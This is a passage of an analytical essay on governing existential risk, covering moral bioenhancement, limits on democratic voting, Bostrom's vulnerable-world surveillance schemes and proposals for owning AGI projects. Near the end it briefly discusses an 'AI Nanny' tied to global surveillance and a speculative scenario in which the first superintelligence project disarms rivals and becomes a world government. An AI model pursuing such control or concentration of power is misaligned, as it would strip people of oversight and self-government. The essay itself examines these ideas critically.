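Persson and Savulescu also reported findings that weaken the case for using oxytocin to widen people's sympathies. Carsten de Dreu and colleagues gave volunteers imaginary dilemmas in which they could sacrifice one person to save several. Those who had taken oxytocin were more willing to sacrifice someone of another race than someone of their own, while race made no significant difference to those who had taken a placebo. In another of the group's experiments, oxytocin increased cooperation within a team but reduced cooperation with outsiders when this protected the team. Persson and Savulescu replied that oxytocin could still help people who had also learned why race is morally irrelevant.

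Persson and Savulescu had similar hopes for common antidepressants that increase the activity of serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain. In one experiment, people who took such a drug shared money more fairly. In another, Molly Crockett and colleagues lowered volunteers' serotonin, and the volunteers rejected unfair offers more often. Persson and Savulescu acknowledged that raising serotonin might therefore make people easier to exploit.

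Later research has badly weakened the case for oxytocin. In 2015 Gideon Nave, Colin Camerer and Michael McCullough reviewed attempts to repeat the trust experiment and found no reliable effect. Carolyn Declerck and colleagues then registered a plan for a much larger version, ran it with 677 volunteers, and reported in 2020 that oxytocin didn't increase trust overall. Ernst Fehr, one of those colleagues, had worked on the original experiment. Scientists also disagree about how much oxytocin from a nasal spray reaches the brain.

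Persson and Savulescu had admitted in 2012 that moral enhancement worthy of the name was practically impossible and might remain so. They asked for research, and the failure of one drug doesn't show that research is pointless. But even the original result fell far short of what they needed, because a person who gives a stranger a little more money in a laboratory may still vote against paying for the safety of people who will live in 2150.

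### Harris and the freedom to fall

Harris objects that moral enhancement could take away the freedom that gives good behaviour its value. He quotes God in Milton's *Paradise Lost*, who says he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall", and argues that there is no virtue in doing what one can't avoid doing. He is happy for people to become better through education or through drugs that improve their thinking in general. He also doubts that a drug could remove an aversion to other races without weakening the aversion to torturers that every decent person should have.

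Persson and Savulescu reply that treatment would leave people free whether or not earlier events fully determine their choices. If earlier events do determine people's choices, and people are still free, a treatment only changes some of the causes, so that people more often do what they already think is right. If earlier events don't fully determine people's choices, no treatment can completely control them. Persson and Savulescu also claim that women are on average more altruistic and less violent than men, for partly biological reasons, and that nobody thinks this makes women less free.

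This is a good answer to the fear that enhanced people would become robots. *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, another reply to Harris, adds that a treatment could reduce a bias or temptation that prevents people from acting on their own judgement, rather than implant an overwhelming new desire to do good. Pugh (2017) points out in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* that Harris still has to explain why the freedom to do wrong is worth more than the good behaviour that would be lost by preserving it. Harris hoped he would have the courage to give up his life for freedom. He can make that choice for himself, but leaving people free to release an engineered plague risks the lives of others who haven't agreed to it.

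But Persson and Savulescu's answer doesn't address the power of whoever administers the treatment. They had imagined a God Machine, a computer that reads every mind and intervenes only when someone is about to commit a terrible act such as murder or rape, changing the person's mind without their noticing. They argue that people who never decide to commit such acts remain as free as before, because the machine never interferes with them. Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, replies that people can be unfree even while the machine does nothing, because they live under a power that can interfere with them. He takes this account of freedom from the political philosopher Philip Pettit. He also thinks any technology for controlling behaviour is much more likely to be used for ill than for good.

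Harris asked how anyone could challenge such a machine. In 2016 Persson and Savulescu suggested that an elected assembly could regularly review the list of acts the machine prevents. But some acts, such as torturing innocent people, would stay on the list permanently, and if members were about to remove one, the machine would change their minds too. To justify this limit on democracy, they said that Germans had democratically elected Hitler in 1933. In fact, the president appointed him chancellor, and his party never won a majority.

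Persson and Savulescu invented the God Machine to test people's intuitions and don't expect anyone to build it, but it is their clearest account of how voters might supervise a technology that changes minds. Many constitutions protect some rights from a simple majority but leave politicians free to argue for changing them. Members of an assembly that supervised the God Machine, however, could never be sure that their approval of it was their own. The machine would fail the democratic test even if it prevented only acts that deserved to be prevented.

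### Who would enhance the enhancers?

People with all the faults Persson and Savulescu describe would have to develop moral enhancement, decide what counts as moral and choose who receives it. Andersson (2014) raises this objection in the full title of *Moral enhancement won't work*, where he states that enhancement will fail for the very reason its supporters claim to want it.

Persson and Savulescu call this the bootstrapping problem. They think societies could easily fund the research, which needn't be expensive, but are much less confident that people would use the results wisely. They offer no real solution and only warn that too much pessimism could end the research before it produces anything useful.

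Persson and Savulescu could give a better answer by developing their own comparison with smokers, who know they should stop and don't. Voters who are ashamed of their selfishness might choose a treatment for it, just as a smoker may ask a doctor for help. This would explain how flawed people could vote for their own improvement, but it also weakens the case that they need drugs. Voters who can see that they are too selfish and agree to a treatment might also agree to a law that makes them pay for the safety of later generations.

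Persson and Savulescu would start moral enhancement with some children, whose dispositions are easier to change. They compare the treatment to moral education, which children also receive without consenting, and think those treated would be quite unlikely to regret it later. But a treatment that changes people's values may also change how they judge the treatment, so a lack of regret would be poor evidence that it was right. Moral education also leaves children able to dispute what they were taught when they grow up, and many do.

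Sparrow doubts that moral bioenhancement would ever work, but still thinks it would strain equality between citizens. In *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement*, he argues that enhancement would have to cover a whole society to do what its supporters want. Someone would then have to decide which citizens' morals needed improving and in what direction. Persson and Savulescu say enhancement would mostly strengthen people's motivation to do what they already believe is right. Yet people sincerely hold opposite beliefs about abortion, eating meat and how much the rich owe the poor, and a government could easily mistake its own side's views for morality.

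Moral bioenhancement also raises an international problem. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the arguments, includes John Shook's prediction that every country would want its neighbours to adopt it first, since a country full of altruists might be easy to exploit. Mark Walker replies that virtuous people needn't be meek. He may be right, but a government that feared its neighbours would want strong evidence of that before enhancing its own citizens.

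### Institutions instead of drugs

Harris argues that societies can restrain bad impulses without changing anyone's brain. He thinks that education, public disapproval and legislation have greatly reduced racism, and that racist behaviour matters more than racist beliefs. Persson and Savulescu suspect that tolerance is often superficial and hides old hostility, and they mention the massacres in Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s. Rwanda is a strong example for them because officials organised much of the killing there, and an institution can't restrain people's worst impulses when those who control it share those impulses.

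Persson and Savulescu's defence of the first premise partly supports Harris, however. They note that pilots, doctors and chefs have hundreds of lives in their hands, and that laws and security measures prevent or discourage them from abusing this power. These restraints work without moral enhancement. Smoking has also fallen sharply in many democracies because voters accepted taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free restaurants, although some smokers needed nicotine patches too.

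Institutions have even protected future generations. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and the layer is slowly recovering. Companies found fairly cheap substitutes for most of the chemicals, so nobody had to give up much. Replacing fossil fuels costs far more, and governments have been much slower to do it. This suggests that Persson and Savulescu's fourth premise is too strong as stated, but more plausible when the sacrifice is large.

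The disagreement is partly about emphasis. Persson and Savulescu think traditional moral education may play the largest part, and that slightly better people would vote for better institutions, which could improve people further. They concede that education or institutional reform might make biomedical treatment unnecessary. Five years later, in *The duty to be morally enhanced* (2017), they still argued that people have a duty to develop and apply safe and cost-effective means of improving their conduct.

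### Rawls without equal votes

In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, Porter and Gibbons share Persson and Savulescu's doubts about voters but would change the political system instead of the people. They start from the work of John Rawls, a defender of liberal democracy and probably the most influential political philosopher of the twentieth century.

Rawls asked which principles of justice people would choose for their society if they didn't know who they would be in it. In this imagined choice, which he called the original position, the parties know general facts about psychology and politics but not their own wealth, talents, religion or generation. Rawls thought they would choose two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, including equal political liberty, which means an equal vote and equal access to public office. The second requires fair equality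 of opportunity and allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst off.

Porter and Gibbons argue that the parties would worry a great deal about existential risk. Because the parties don't know when they will live, they must choose principles they would want earlier generations to have followed, and nobody would want their ancestors to have been careless with humanity's survival. Rawls also accepted that meeting people's basic needs comes before even the basic liberties, since people can't use their liberties without food and safety. Ord puts the total existential risk over the next century at about 1 in 6, and Porter and Gibbons think the parties would worry even if the true figure were ten times lower.

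The parties would also know that one vote almost never decides an election, so most people have little reason to study policy or give up a comforting belief that their friends share. Politicians gain from benefits that voters can see before the next election, and people who aren't yet born can't punish them for the costs. Such a system is particularly ill-suited to dealing with existential risks, which are mostly unlikely, distant and technical.

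The parties can't know that every alternative is worse. Porter and Gibbons mention epistocracy, which gives more power to the well informed, and lottocracy, in which citizens chosen by lot make the laws. They conclude that the parties have a significant reason not to insist on equal political liberty, and should let societies experiment with systems that keep all the other liberties. They don't claim that any such system would be safer than democracy, or that this reason outweighs every other, including Rawls's argument that equal political liberty supports people's self-respect.

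One objection is that a large electorate can be wiser than its members. The eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet showed that if voters decide independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority becomes more reliable as the electorate grows. With 101 voters, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time if each voter has a 60 per cent chance of being right, but only about 2 per cent of the time if each has a 40 per cent chance. Porter and Gibbons think voters are often more likely to be wrong than right on complex questions, and that existential risk is seldom on the ballot. They also consider reforms that keep elections, such as an ombudsman for future generations, but reply that concern for the future does little good if people misunderstand the danger.

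Porter and Gibbons reach a modest conclusion, but their argument proves too much. They ask whether democracy always minimises existential risk, a test no system could pass. Nobody knows whether free speech or religious liberty always minimises it either, and they accept that the parties may have reason to give up other liberties if these turn out to hinder safety. Their argument for giving up the vote could therefore also justify removing the rights that were supposed to make the experiment acceptable.

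The parties would also have to consider how an experiment might end. Porter and Gibbons, like the transhumanist George Dvorsky, count permanent, inescapable oppression as an existential catastrophe. In *Risks posed by political extremism* (2009), Dvorsky expected fear of catastrophe to push governments towards emergency powers, and called totalitarianism an existential risk in itself. People who give up equal votes to reduce one existential risk may increase another, because they lose the easiest peaceful way to stop the experiment.

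### How democracies and autocracies compare

To show that equal votes make humanity less safe, researchers would need to compare countries that differ in how they choose their rulers but are similar in wealth, civil liberties and technical skill. They would also need to measure something other than extinction, since nobody could study it afterwards. Smaller disasters and long-term precautions are the obvious candidates, though a government that handles floods well may still regulate laboratories badly.

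The evidence mostly favours democracies over present-day autocracies. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues found that democracy makes countries richer, and Amartya Sen argued that no functioning democracy with a free press has had a major famine. Tens of millions of people died in China's famine of 1959 to 1961, while local officials reported imaginary harvests to leaders who punished bad news. The famine evidence fits Hughes's argument that open societies find dangers sooner. Porter and Gibbons don't deny that democracies have done better, but many scholars credit this to liberal institutions such as free markets and independent courts rather than to elections.

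The record is more mixed on modern risks. Stefan Wurster found that democracies had, at best, an advantage only on local and technically easy environmental problems. The UK has roughly halved its greenhouse gas emissions since 1990, partly by importing goods it used to make. Persson and Savulescu doubted that China's government would switch to clean cars. China has since become the world's largest maker of electric vehicles, but it also burns more coal than all other countries combined.

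Democracies and autocracies also both had mixed records on COVID-19. Porter and Gibbons criticise the democracies' response, but Taiwan and New Zealand had far fewer deaths per person than the United States in the first two years. In China, police reprimanded a doctor who warned his colleagues about the new disease. The government then contained the virus for nearly three years with harsh lockdowns, and ended them suddenly while many old people were still not fully vaccinated.

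Asteroids are a better test of concern for the distant future, and Porter and Gibbons cite them as a danger that may be millions of years away. The US government has still paid astronomers for decades to look for them, and in 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit. The programme is cheap and no powerful industry opposes it, but it shows that an elected government can prepare for a remote danger that few voters think about.

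None of these comparisons includes the liberal but undemocratic systems that Porter and Gibbons have in mind. The nearest historical examples are not encouraging. Britain in the 1840s had a lively press and independent courts, but only a small minority of adults could vote for its parliament, and about a million people died in the Irish famine under its rule. Hong Kong's residents long had extensive civil liberties but couldn't choose their government, and they lost many of those liberties after Beijing imposed a security law in 2020. Neither place was an epistocracy or a lottocracy, and a vote in Hong Kong might not have stopped Beijing. But people in both places depended on rulers they couldn't remove, as would anyone left without a vote in one of Porter and Gibbons's experiments.

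## Bostrom's preventive policing and global governance

Porter and Gibbons asked who should choose a government, while Bostrom has been more interested in what governments would have to be able to do. In 2002 he argued that preventing extinction could justify overriding a country's sovereignty, by force if necessary. By 2019 he was describing two much larger powers. States would watch their own people closely enough to stop almost any attack in advance, and a global authority would make every state do so. He didn't quite recommend either. In 2025 he proposed a much less drastic institution, an AI company whose shares people all over the world can buy.

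### The singleton

A pre-emptive strike would remove one danger in one country, but keeping every country in check indefinitely would take what Bostrom calls a singleton. *What Is a Singleton?* (2006) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, strong enough to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its territory, including taxes. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everybody shared, with effective means of enforcement.

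The definition covers only the agency's power, so life under a singleton could be good or bad. Bostrom thought a singleton could end wars and arms races between states. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) he had also argued that unrestrained competition might eventually favour descendants who worked efficiently and enjoyed nothing, and that only a singleton could reliably prevent this. But a bad singleton would have no rival to defeat it or to show its subjects a better way to live, and in 2002 he had listed a repressive world regime as an existential risk. Whether a singleton prevented an existential catastrophe or became one would therefore depend on institutional details that he didn't supply.

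### Black balls

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people can't put a ball back. The hypothesis is that continued invention will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation first gets far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition".

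He defines this condition by three features of the present world:

1. States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
2. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
3. People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

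Bostrom sets the threshold for "devastation" at the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He set it below existential catastrophe because he thinks even people who hate surveillance would accept a lot of it to prevent disasters on that scale. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

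Bostrom sorts the possible black balls by what goes wrong, and his first example (Type 1) is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass would have been enough. To persuade his colleagues to stop publishing, Szilard would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. Sooner or later many people would know it, and some would destroy cities out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what would happen. Hundreds of bombers acting separately could end civilisation, though no single one could. Fewer attackers would be enough if each did more damage. If five semi-skilled people could spend a year making a pathogen that killed billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation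 would probably last only a few years.

In "safe first strike" (Type 2a), the danger comes from a few powerful actors with an incentive to do enormous harm. Missile submarines helped keep the Cold War stable because neither superpower could expect to destroy the other's fleet and escape retaliation. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, the side that struck first would have survived relatively unharmed, and both sides would have been afraid to wait.

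In Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario (Type 2b), the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, so the world faces warming of 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. This scenario needs no powerful actor. Each driver still gains from driving, and each journey does almost no damage by itself.

The last kind (Type 0) is an honest mistake. In "surprising strangelets", a physics experiment starts a reaction that turns ordinary matter into strange matter and destroys the planet. Physicists consider the chance negligible, but their analysis could contain an error. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Bostrom reserves this category for cases in which well-coordinated people would still have gone ahead. If the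 Manhattan Project's scientists had known of a 1 per cent chance that their test would ignite the atmosphere, and had run it anyway for fear of a German bomb, he would class the result with the first strike, because a race had caused it.

The classification is useful because it separates problems that require different institutions. A race requires an enforceable agreement, while a hidden error requires better review, which neither police nor a world authority would necessarily provide. Bostrom concedes in a note that leaders with powerful surveillance might be either more or less prone to foolish decisions.

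### Why he pairs policing with governance

Bostrom first considers milder measures. Stopping all invention is hardly realistic, and by his own definition it would be an existential catastrophe. He does think people can usefully delay dangerous technologies and speed up defences against them. For example, he advises physicists not to develop cheaper laser methods of enriching uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear energy would not make up for making bombs easier to build. This approach gains time but doesn't help against a weapon that has no defence.

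Changing people's motives, as Persson and Savulescu wanted, does little about easy nukes. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce this risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. An invented example shows how he could arrive at such a figure. Suppose 10,000 people would use a new weapon, and nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. The number could be anywhere from 1 to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Cutting the would-be attackers to 5,000 saves civilisation only if the weapon requires between 5,000 and 10,000 of them, which has about a 7.5 per cent chance of being true. Kinder motives could help more with a first strike, which only a few governments can launch. Bostrom also grants that slightly more benevolent people might support better institutions, much as Persson and Savulescu hoped.

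That leaves policing and global governance, each of which would fill a gap in the other. Police can't prevent a first strike, because their own government has the incentive to attack. Better control at home might even make war more likely. As Bostrom notes, the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at taxation, conscription and propaganda. To prevent a first strike, a global authority could order every country to dismantle its nuclear weapons and admit inspectors, and it might keep some weapons itself in case any country cheated. Once such an authority exists, the solution does become "trivial", as Bostrom says, but creating one is the hard part.

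Some dangers require both preventive policing and global governance. If one person could release a pathogen that killed billions, a single country that failed to watch its citizens would leave everybody exposed. Bostrom compares such a country, even a well-run one whose constitution protects privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates. Hughes's inspectors would have visited laboratories, whereas Bostrom's authority would have to make sure that governments monitored whole populations.

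Bostrom doesn't think the world can safely wait for a black ball to appear before strengthening preventive policing and global governance. Both Cold War superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, and disarmament could have saved them trillions of dollars, yet decades of effort produced only limited reductions. A new weapon might leave much less time. A biology laboratory could publish a result one week, and the next week a blogger could explain how to use it to kill millions. Officials would have days or hours to respond, but a reliable surveillance system would take years to build.

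### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates the most intensive kind of policing with a scheme he calls the High-tech Panopticon. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones facing all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and software classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and which objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the software passes the feed to an officer at a "patriot monitoring station", who can ask the wearer for an explanation or send police or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors already monitor them, as in most buildings and vehicles.

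Bostrom writes that if the price of monitoring one person for a year fell to about US$140, covering everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He doesn't estimate what it would have cost in 2019. At $140 each, monitoring the 7.7 billion people then alive would have cost nearly $1.1 trillion a year, a little over half of what the world spent on its armed forces. That was under 1 per cent of world output adjusted for local prices, but about 1.2 per cent at market exchange rates. Bostrom thinks the system would plausibly pay for itself, because it would nearly eliminate many crimes and much of the spending on courts and prisons.

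The scheme includes several safeguards. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide names and faces until an investigator needs them, and both software and people watch the officers for abuse. In a note, Bostrom suggests replacing the officer's first look with a kind of jury of a hundred randomly chosen citizens. They would watch an anonymous version of the feed, which would go to the authorities only if at least ten of them found it suspicious. Another note describes a partial version in which only people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern" would have to wear tags. Bostrom also wants designers to consider "structured transparency", in which several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate, and officials would receive only the information they legitimately needed.

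Bostrom's conclusions are much narrower than this scheme. He recommends modest steps in biology, such as background checks on laboratory staff, better protection for whistleblowers, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that fewer people own DNA synthesis machines. He also believes that only the combination of very effective policing and strong global governance could protect civilisation against black balls in general. He says this is a reason to favour both, and that its strength is roughly proportional to the probability of the hypothesis. But other reasons might outweigh it, and he offers "no judgment about the overall balance of these arguments".

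Bostrom describes the Panopticon and the policy of locking up anyone with more than a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city, but he advocates neither. He chose the tag's Orwellian name to remind readers how a government might use it. He says that, as far as his hypothesis is concerned, it would "theoretically be satisfactory" for one dominant superpower to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency, but this doesn't mean he wants that to happen.

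Readers could easily miss these distinctions. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, readers worried that such a vivid scheme would stick in people's minds, and one suggested making the passage duller. Bostrom is partly responsible, because he chose to say almost nothing about the drawbacks of surveillance and world government, which he thought were well known. He also never put a probability on his hypothesis, so even a reader who accepts his whole argument can't tell whether to support the policy.

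### How good the police would have to be

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a million people each have the means to devastate civilisation single-handedly, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using them in any year. The chance that nobody attacks in a given year is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of at least one attack is about 63 per cent.

Police who stopped 99 per cent of attempts would reduce this risk to about 1 per cent a year. Few police forces come close to that record, but the risk over a century would still be about 63 per cent. To bring the risk for the whole century down to 1 per cent, the police would have to stop 99.99 per cent of attempts. Ordinary policing is not enough in this example, which supports Bostrom's insistence on "extremely high reliability" and shows how little room his system leaves for corruption, boredom or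 broken equipment.

Suppose the authorities screen the same million people once a year and wrongly flag 0.1 per cent of those who are innocent. Only about one person in the million will attack that year, so even a screen that never misses an attacker would flag about 1,000 innocent people for each attacker. If officials couldn't tell who had the means to attack and had to screen all 8 billion people on Earth, they would wrongly flag about 8 million.

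Bostrom thinks that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every plotter. The hypothetical screen would flag about a thousand innocent people for every attacker. Each person flagged would have only about a 0.1 per cent chance of being an attacker, well below the 1 per cent threshold for detention that he mentions.

A flag needn't lead to prison. In the Panopticon an officer would first ask what the wearer was doing, and a second check could clear most of the innocent. Bostrom's jury might do this quite well. If each of the hundred citizens wrongly suspected an innocent person 5 per cent of the time, and they judged independently, at least ten would do so in only about 28 of 1,000 false alarms. But if each was wrong 10 per cent of the time, more than half of the false alarms would go through. People also share prejudices,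 so their mistakes are not independent. A chemist, an immigrant with unfamiliar religious customs or someone with a mental illness might have to explain themselves every week, while most people never heard from an officer at all.

The Panopticon fails the liberal test even if it makes no mistakes, because officials record people nobody has reason to suspect. It could in principle pass the democratic test if voters could remove the people in charge and switch it off, but a government that can watch every opponent's meetings is unusually hard to remove.

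### The danger of lasting tyranny

The economist Bryan Caplan had made the main argument against such a system in 2008, in *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter in a book that Bostrom and Ćirković edited. Caplan gave two main reasons why totalitarian governments have so far been fairly short-lived. Dictators die, and their successors may not share their convictions, as happened after Stalin and Mao. Totalitarian states have also had freer and richer neighbours, which gave their subjects somewhere to escape to and made their leaders look bad by comparison. A totalitarian world government would have no neighbours, so one of the main causes of collapse would be gone, and new technology might help its rulers manage the succession.

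Caplan put the chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last at least another thousand at 5 per cent. He lowered this to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries didn't decrease, and raised it to 25 per cent if only one remained. These are guesses, as he knew, but there is some historical support for his reasoning. East Germany had one of the most thorough secret police forces in history, with about 90,000 full-time staff for some 16 million people. In 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria and thousands of East Germans left through it, which they couldn't have done under a single world state. The East German government fell within months.

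Bostrom grants much of this. He writes that a world government would create a single point of failure. If a pernicious ideology or interest group captured it, the rulers might never allow an experiment that could reveal a better system. He also quotes the writer Julian Sanchez's warning that even cameras used scrupulously for many years would be hard to dismantle and too tempting for later officials. He accepts that a surveillance system on standby would be a kind of "turnkey totalitarianism".

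Bostrom replies that the system has to suppress only acts that nearly everyone opposes, and that structured transparency might make it hard to use for anything else. He adds that a careful project started in calm times might prevent a worse one, because a frightened government that had just lost a city would build its own system quickly and with fewer safeguards. Finally, he argues that even if the project raised the risk of totalitarianism, protection against the worst attacks might be worth that risk.

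Bostrom's best point is about timing. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, within seven weeks of the September 2001 attacks. But his point supports agreeing on strict limits early, which a government could do without building the cameras. His reply about safeguards is weaker, because a tag that can recognise someone making a bomb can also recognise someone printing a leaflet. Independent parties could refuse permission for the second use, but under a singleton it is unclear who would be independent of the government or able to make it accept a refusal.

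Bostrom's willingness to accept some risk of tyranny is also hard to reconcile with his earlier work. A disaster that killed 15 per cent of humanity would be horrific, but the survivors could rebuild. A permanent tyranny would be an existential catastrophe by the definition he gave in 2002. Someone who shares his priorities could reasonably accept a small risk of permanent tyranny to prevent a pathogen from killing everyone, but the same risk would be much harder to justify for preventing a disaster that just meets his threshold for devastation.

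### Looking into the urn

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes two things that governments could do before resorting to anything like the Panopticon. He presents them as additions to Bostrom's ideas and accepts that, if humanity is unlucky, something like universal surveillance may prove necessary.

Ćirković's first proposal is to map technology in advance. He objects that Bostrom treats invention almost as a matter of chance. Real technologies grow out of earlier ones, and he thinks researchers could chart the connections like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, where a player must discover one thing before another. He compares the researchers to a car mechanic, who doesn't know every part in detail but has a good idea of what each group of parts does and which are likely to fail. The map would identify the black balls so that people could leave them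 in the urn. It would build on the work of people like Drexler, who asks what known physics permits before anyone can build it.

The proposal would make Bostrom's advice about the order of inventions much easier to follow, since it is hard to delay a dangerous technology without knowing what leads to it. But a map of the easiest ways to destroy civilisation would also help anyone who wanted to do so. Bostrom warns that risk assessment can increase risk by producing such information, and Ćirković doesn't discuss how the mapmakers would keep their results safe. Secrecy would make it hard for outsiders to check whether the mapmakers had labelled the right research as dangerous.

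Ćirković's other proposal is that governments should oppose totalitarian movements and help people leave them. He argues that totalitarianism helps to create the people who might use a black ball, and he names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a young astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Red Guards kill her father during China's Cultural Revolution, and she comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which surveillance slowly turns into totalitarianism and drives more people to want everything destroyed.

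A novel is weak evidence for a claim about terrorists, and some of the best-known real cases don't fit. The members of Aum Shinrikyo, for example, grew up in democratic Japan. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and the earlier invented example illustrates how much it could matter. If police stopped 99 per cent of attempts but their methods produced ten times as many would-be attackers, the annual risk would be nearly 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent. The surveillance would still be better than nothing unless the number of would-be attackers rose a hundredfold. But this calculation assumes that the newly radicalised people are outside the system, and a few disillusioned officers at the monitoring stations could do far more damage.

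### From the right experts to shareholders

In 2019 Bostrom left open who should run the institutions he described. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, his paper with Dafoe and Flynn the following year, came closer to an answer. The three wanted institutions that would listen to the right experts, though someone would still have to decide which experts those were. The paper set out aims for AI policy that people with quite different values could share. Since everyone would bear the risks of superintelligence, they wanted everyone to receive some of the benefits. They also wanted the world to be capable of drastic measures if countries were about to fail catastrophically to coordinate.

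Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and transhumanist who favours open and decentralised development, has accused Bostrom of "AI vanguardism", the wish to leave the most important decisions about AI to a small and supposedly trustworthy elite. The 2020 paper gives the charge some support. But in 2012 Goertzel himself considered whether humanity should build an "AI Nanny", a machine somewhat more intelligent than people and connected to worldwide surveillance, to hold back dangerous technologies until people understood them better.

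In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Bostrom asks the narrower question of who should own and control the projects that build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to transform most of the economy and national security. He proposes that one or more companies build it, open to investors worldwide and working under rules set by their home country's government. That government would promise not to nationalise the companies or seize foreigners' shares.

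Bostrom gives three reasons for the model. Courts and governments already understand property rights, so these may hold up better under pressure than a new institution would. Wide ownership would give powerful people in many countries a personal interest in protecting the arrangement, and might make rival states a little less desperate to win a race. The model is also achievable soon because it is close to what already exists. In a preamble to the version on the online forum LessWrong, he called it "basically the status quo" and said he was not strongly convinced it was right, but wanted people to be able to compare it with the alternatives.

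Those alternatives take their names from earlier projects:

- A Manhattan Project for AGI would put development under the US government. Bostrom thinks this could concentrate power dangerously in the security services, and it would exclude the 95.8 per cent of humanity who live elsewhere.
- A CERN for AGI would follow the European physics laboratory that several governments run together. It would be fairer to other countries, but slow to set up and expensive for taxpayers. Staff from many countries would also make secrets hard to keep.
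- An Intelsat for AGI would copy the consortium that built a worldwide satellite network, in which member countries held shares and had votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use. Bostrom likes its commercial side but would let private people invest too. He concedes that a partnership of governments might seem more legitimate than a foreign company, and would stop most of the tax revenue from going to the United States.

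He also uses the Gini coefficient to argue that his model is fairer than nationalisation. The coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. If all Americans had equal stakes in a national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient for the world would be about 0.96. He estimates the figure for share ownership worldwide at 0.90 to 0.92. By this measure his model is slightly less unequal, although both are extremely unequal.

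The comparison works better for profits than for control. In one of Bostrom's examples, some shares carry one vote and others, partly meant for founders, carry 1,000. If, for example, founders held 1 per cent of the shares, all with 1,000 votes, and everyone else held single-vote shares, the founders would have 1,000 votes for every 99 held by the public, or about 91 per cent. Bostrom says his numbers are only illustrative and that votes should ideally be spread widely. But he also expects events to move too fast for ordinary regulation, so a great deal would depend on the values and competence of whoever held the key positions. This is a very clear example of what Goertzel was complaining about.

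A company of this kind easily passes the liberal test, since it doesn't watch anyone or make anyone buy its shares. It does poorly on the democratic test. Shareholders can vote out directors, but people who can't afford shares would have to rely on their own governments, pension funds or charities. Bostrom answers that they would have even less influence over a secret American project, which is probably true. He also suggests giving several countries electronic keys to the company's data centres, so that, for instance, any two-thirds of them could together shut the machines down. This resembles the independent permissions he wanted for surveillance in 2019, but the countries would hold the keys mainly to protect investors' contracts.

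Bell and Taillandier contrast the extropians with transhumanists who want to govern technology globally through a mixture of state and market regulation. Bostrom has moved towards the market side of that mixture, but this does not show that he has changed his mind about policing. Owning shares in an AI company would not stop someone from releasing a pathogen, and he offers the model only for the period before full superintelligence. The model would also leave much of the semi-anarchic condition in place. In 2019 he used the race to build superintelligence as a real example of a Type 2a danger, because a developer who pauses to make a system safe may lose to one who doesn't. That danger would remain if several companies competed under his model.

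He therefore also considers a version with a single company, in which the US government would suppress its competitors or force them to merge with it. He does not choose between one company and many. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, tentatively prefers a project run by several governments to regulated private enterprise. A monopoly would leave more time for safety, but the author also lists the abuse of concentrated power among its risks.

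A single project might become a singleton regardless of who owned it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes how the first project to build superintelligence might quickly automate the economy, disarm every other military power and prevent anyone from building a rival. The author calls this speculative. If it happened to a company built on Bostrom's model, the company's voting shareholders would have elected the board of a world government. Only the government of the country where the company was based could have stopped them beforehand.

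## Bodies for future generations inside elected government

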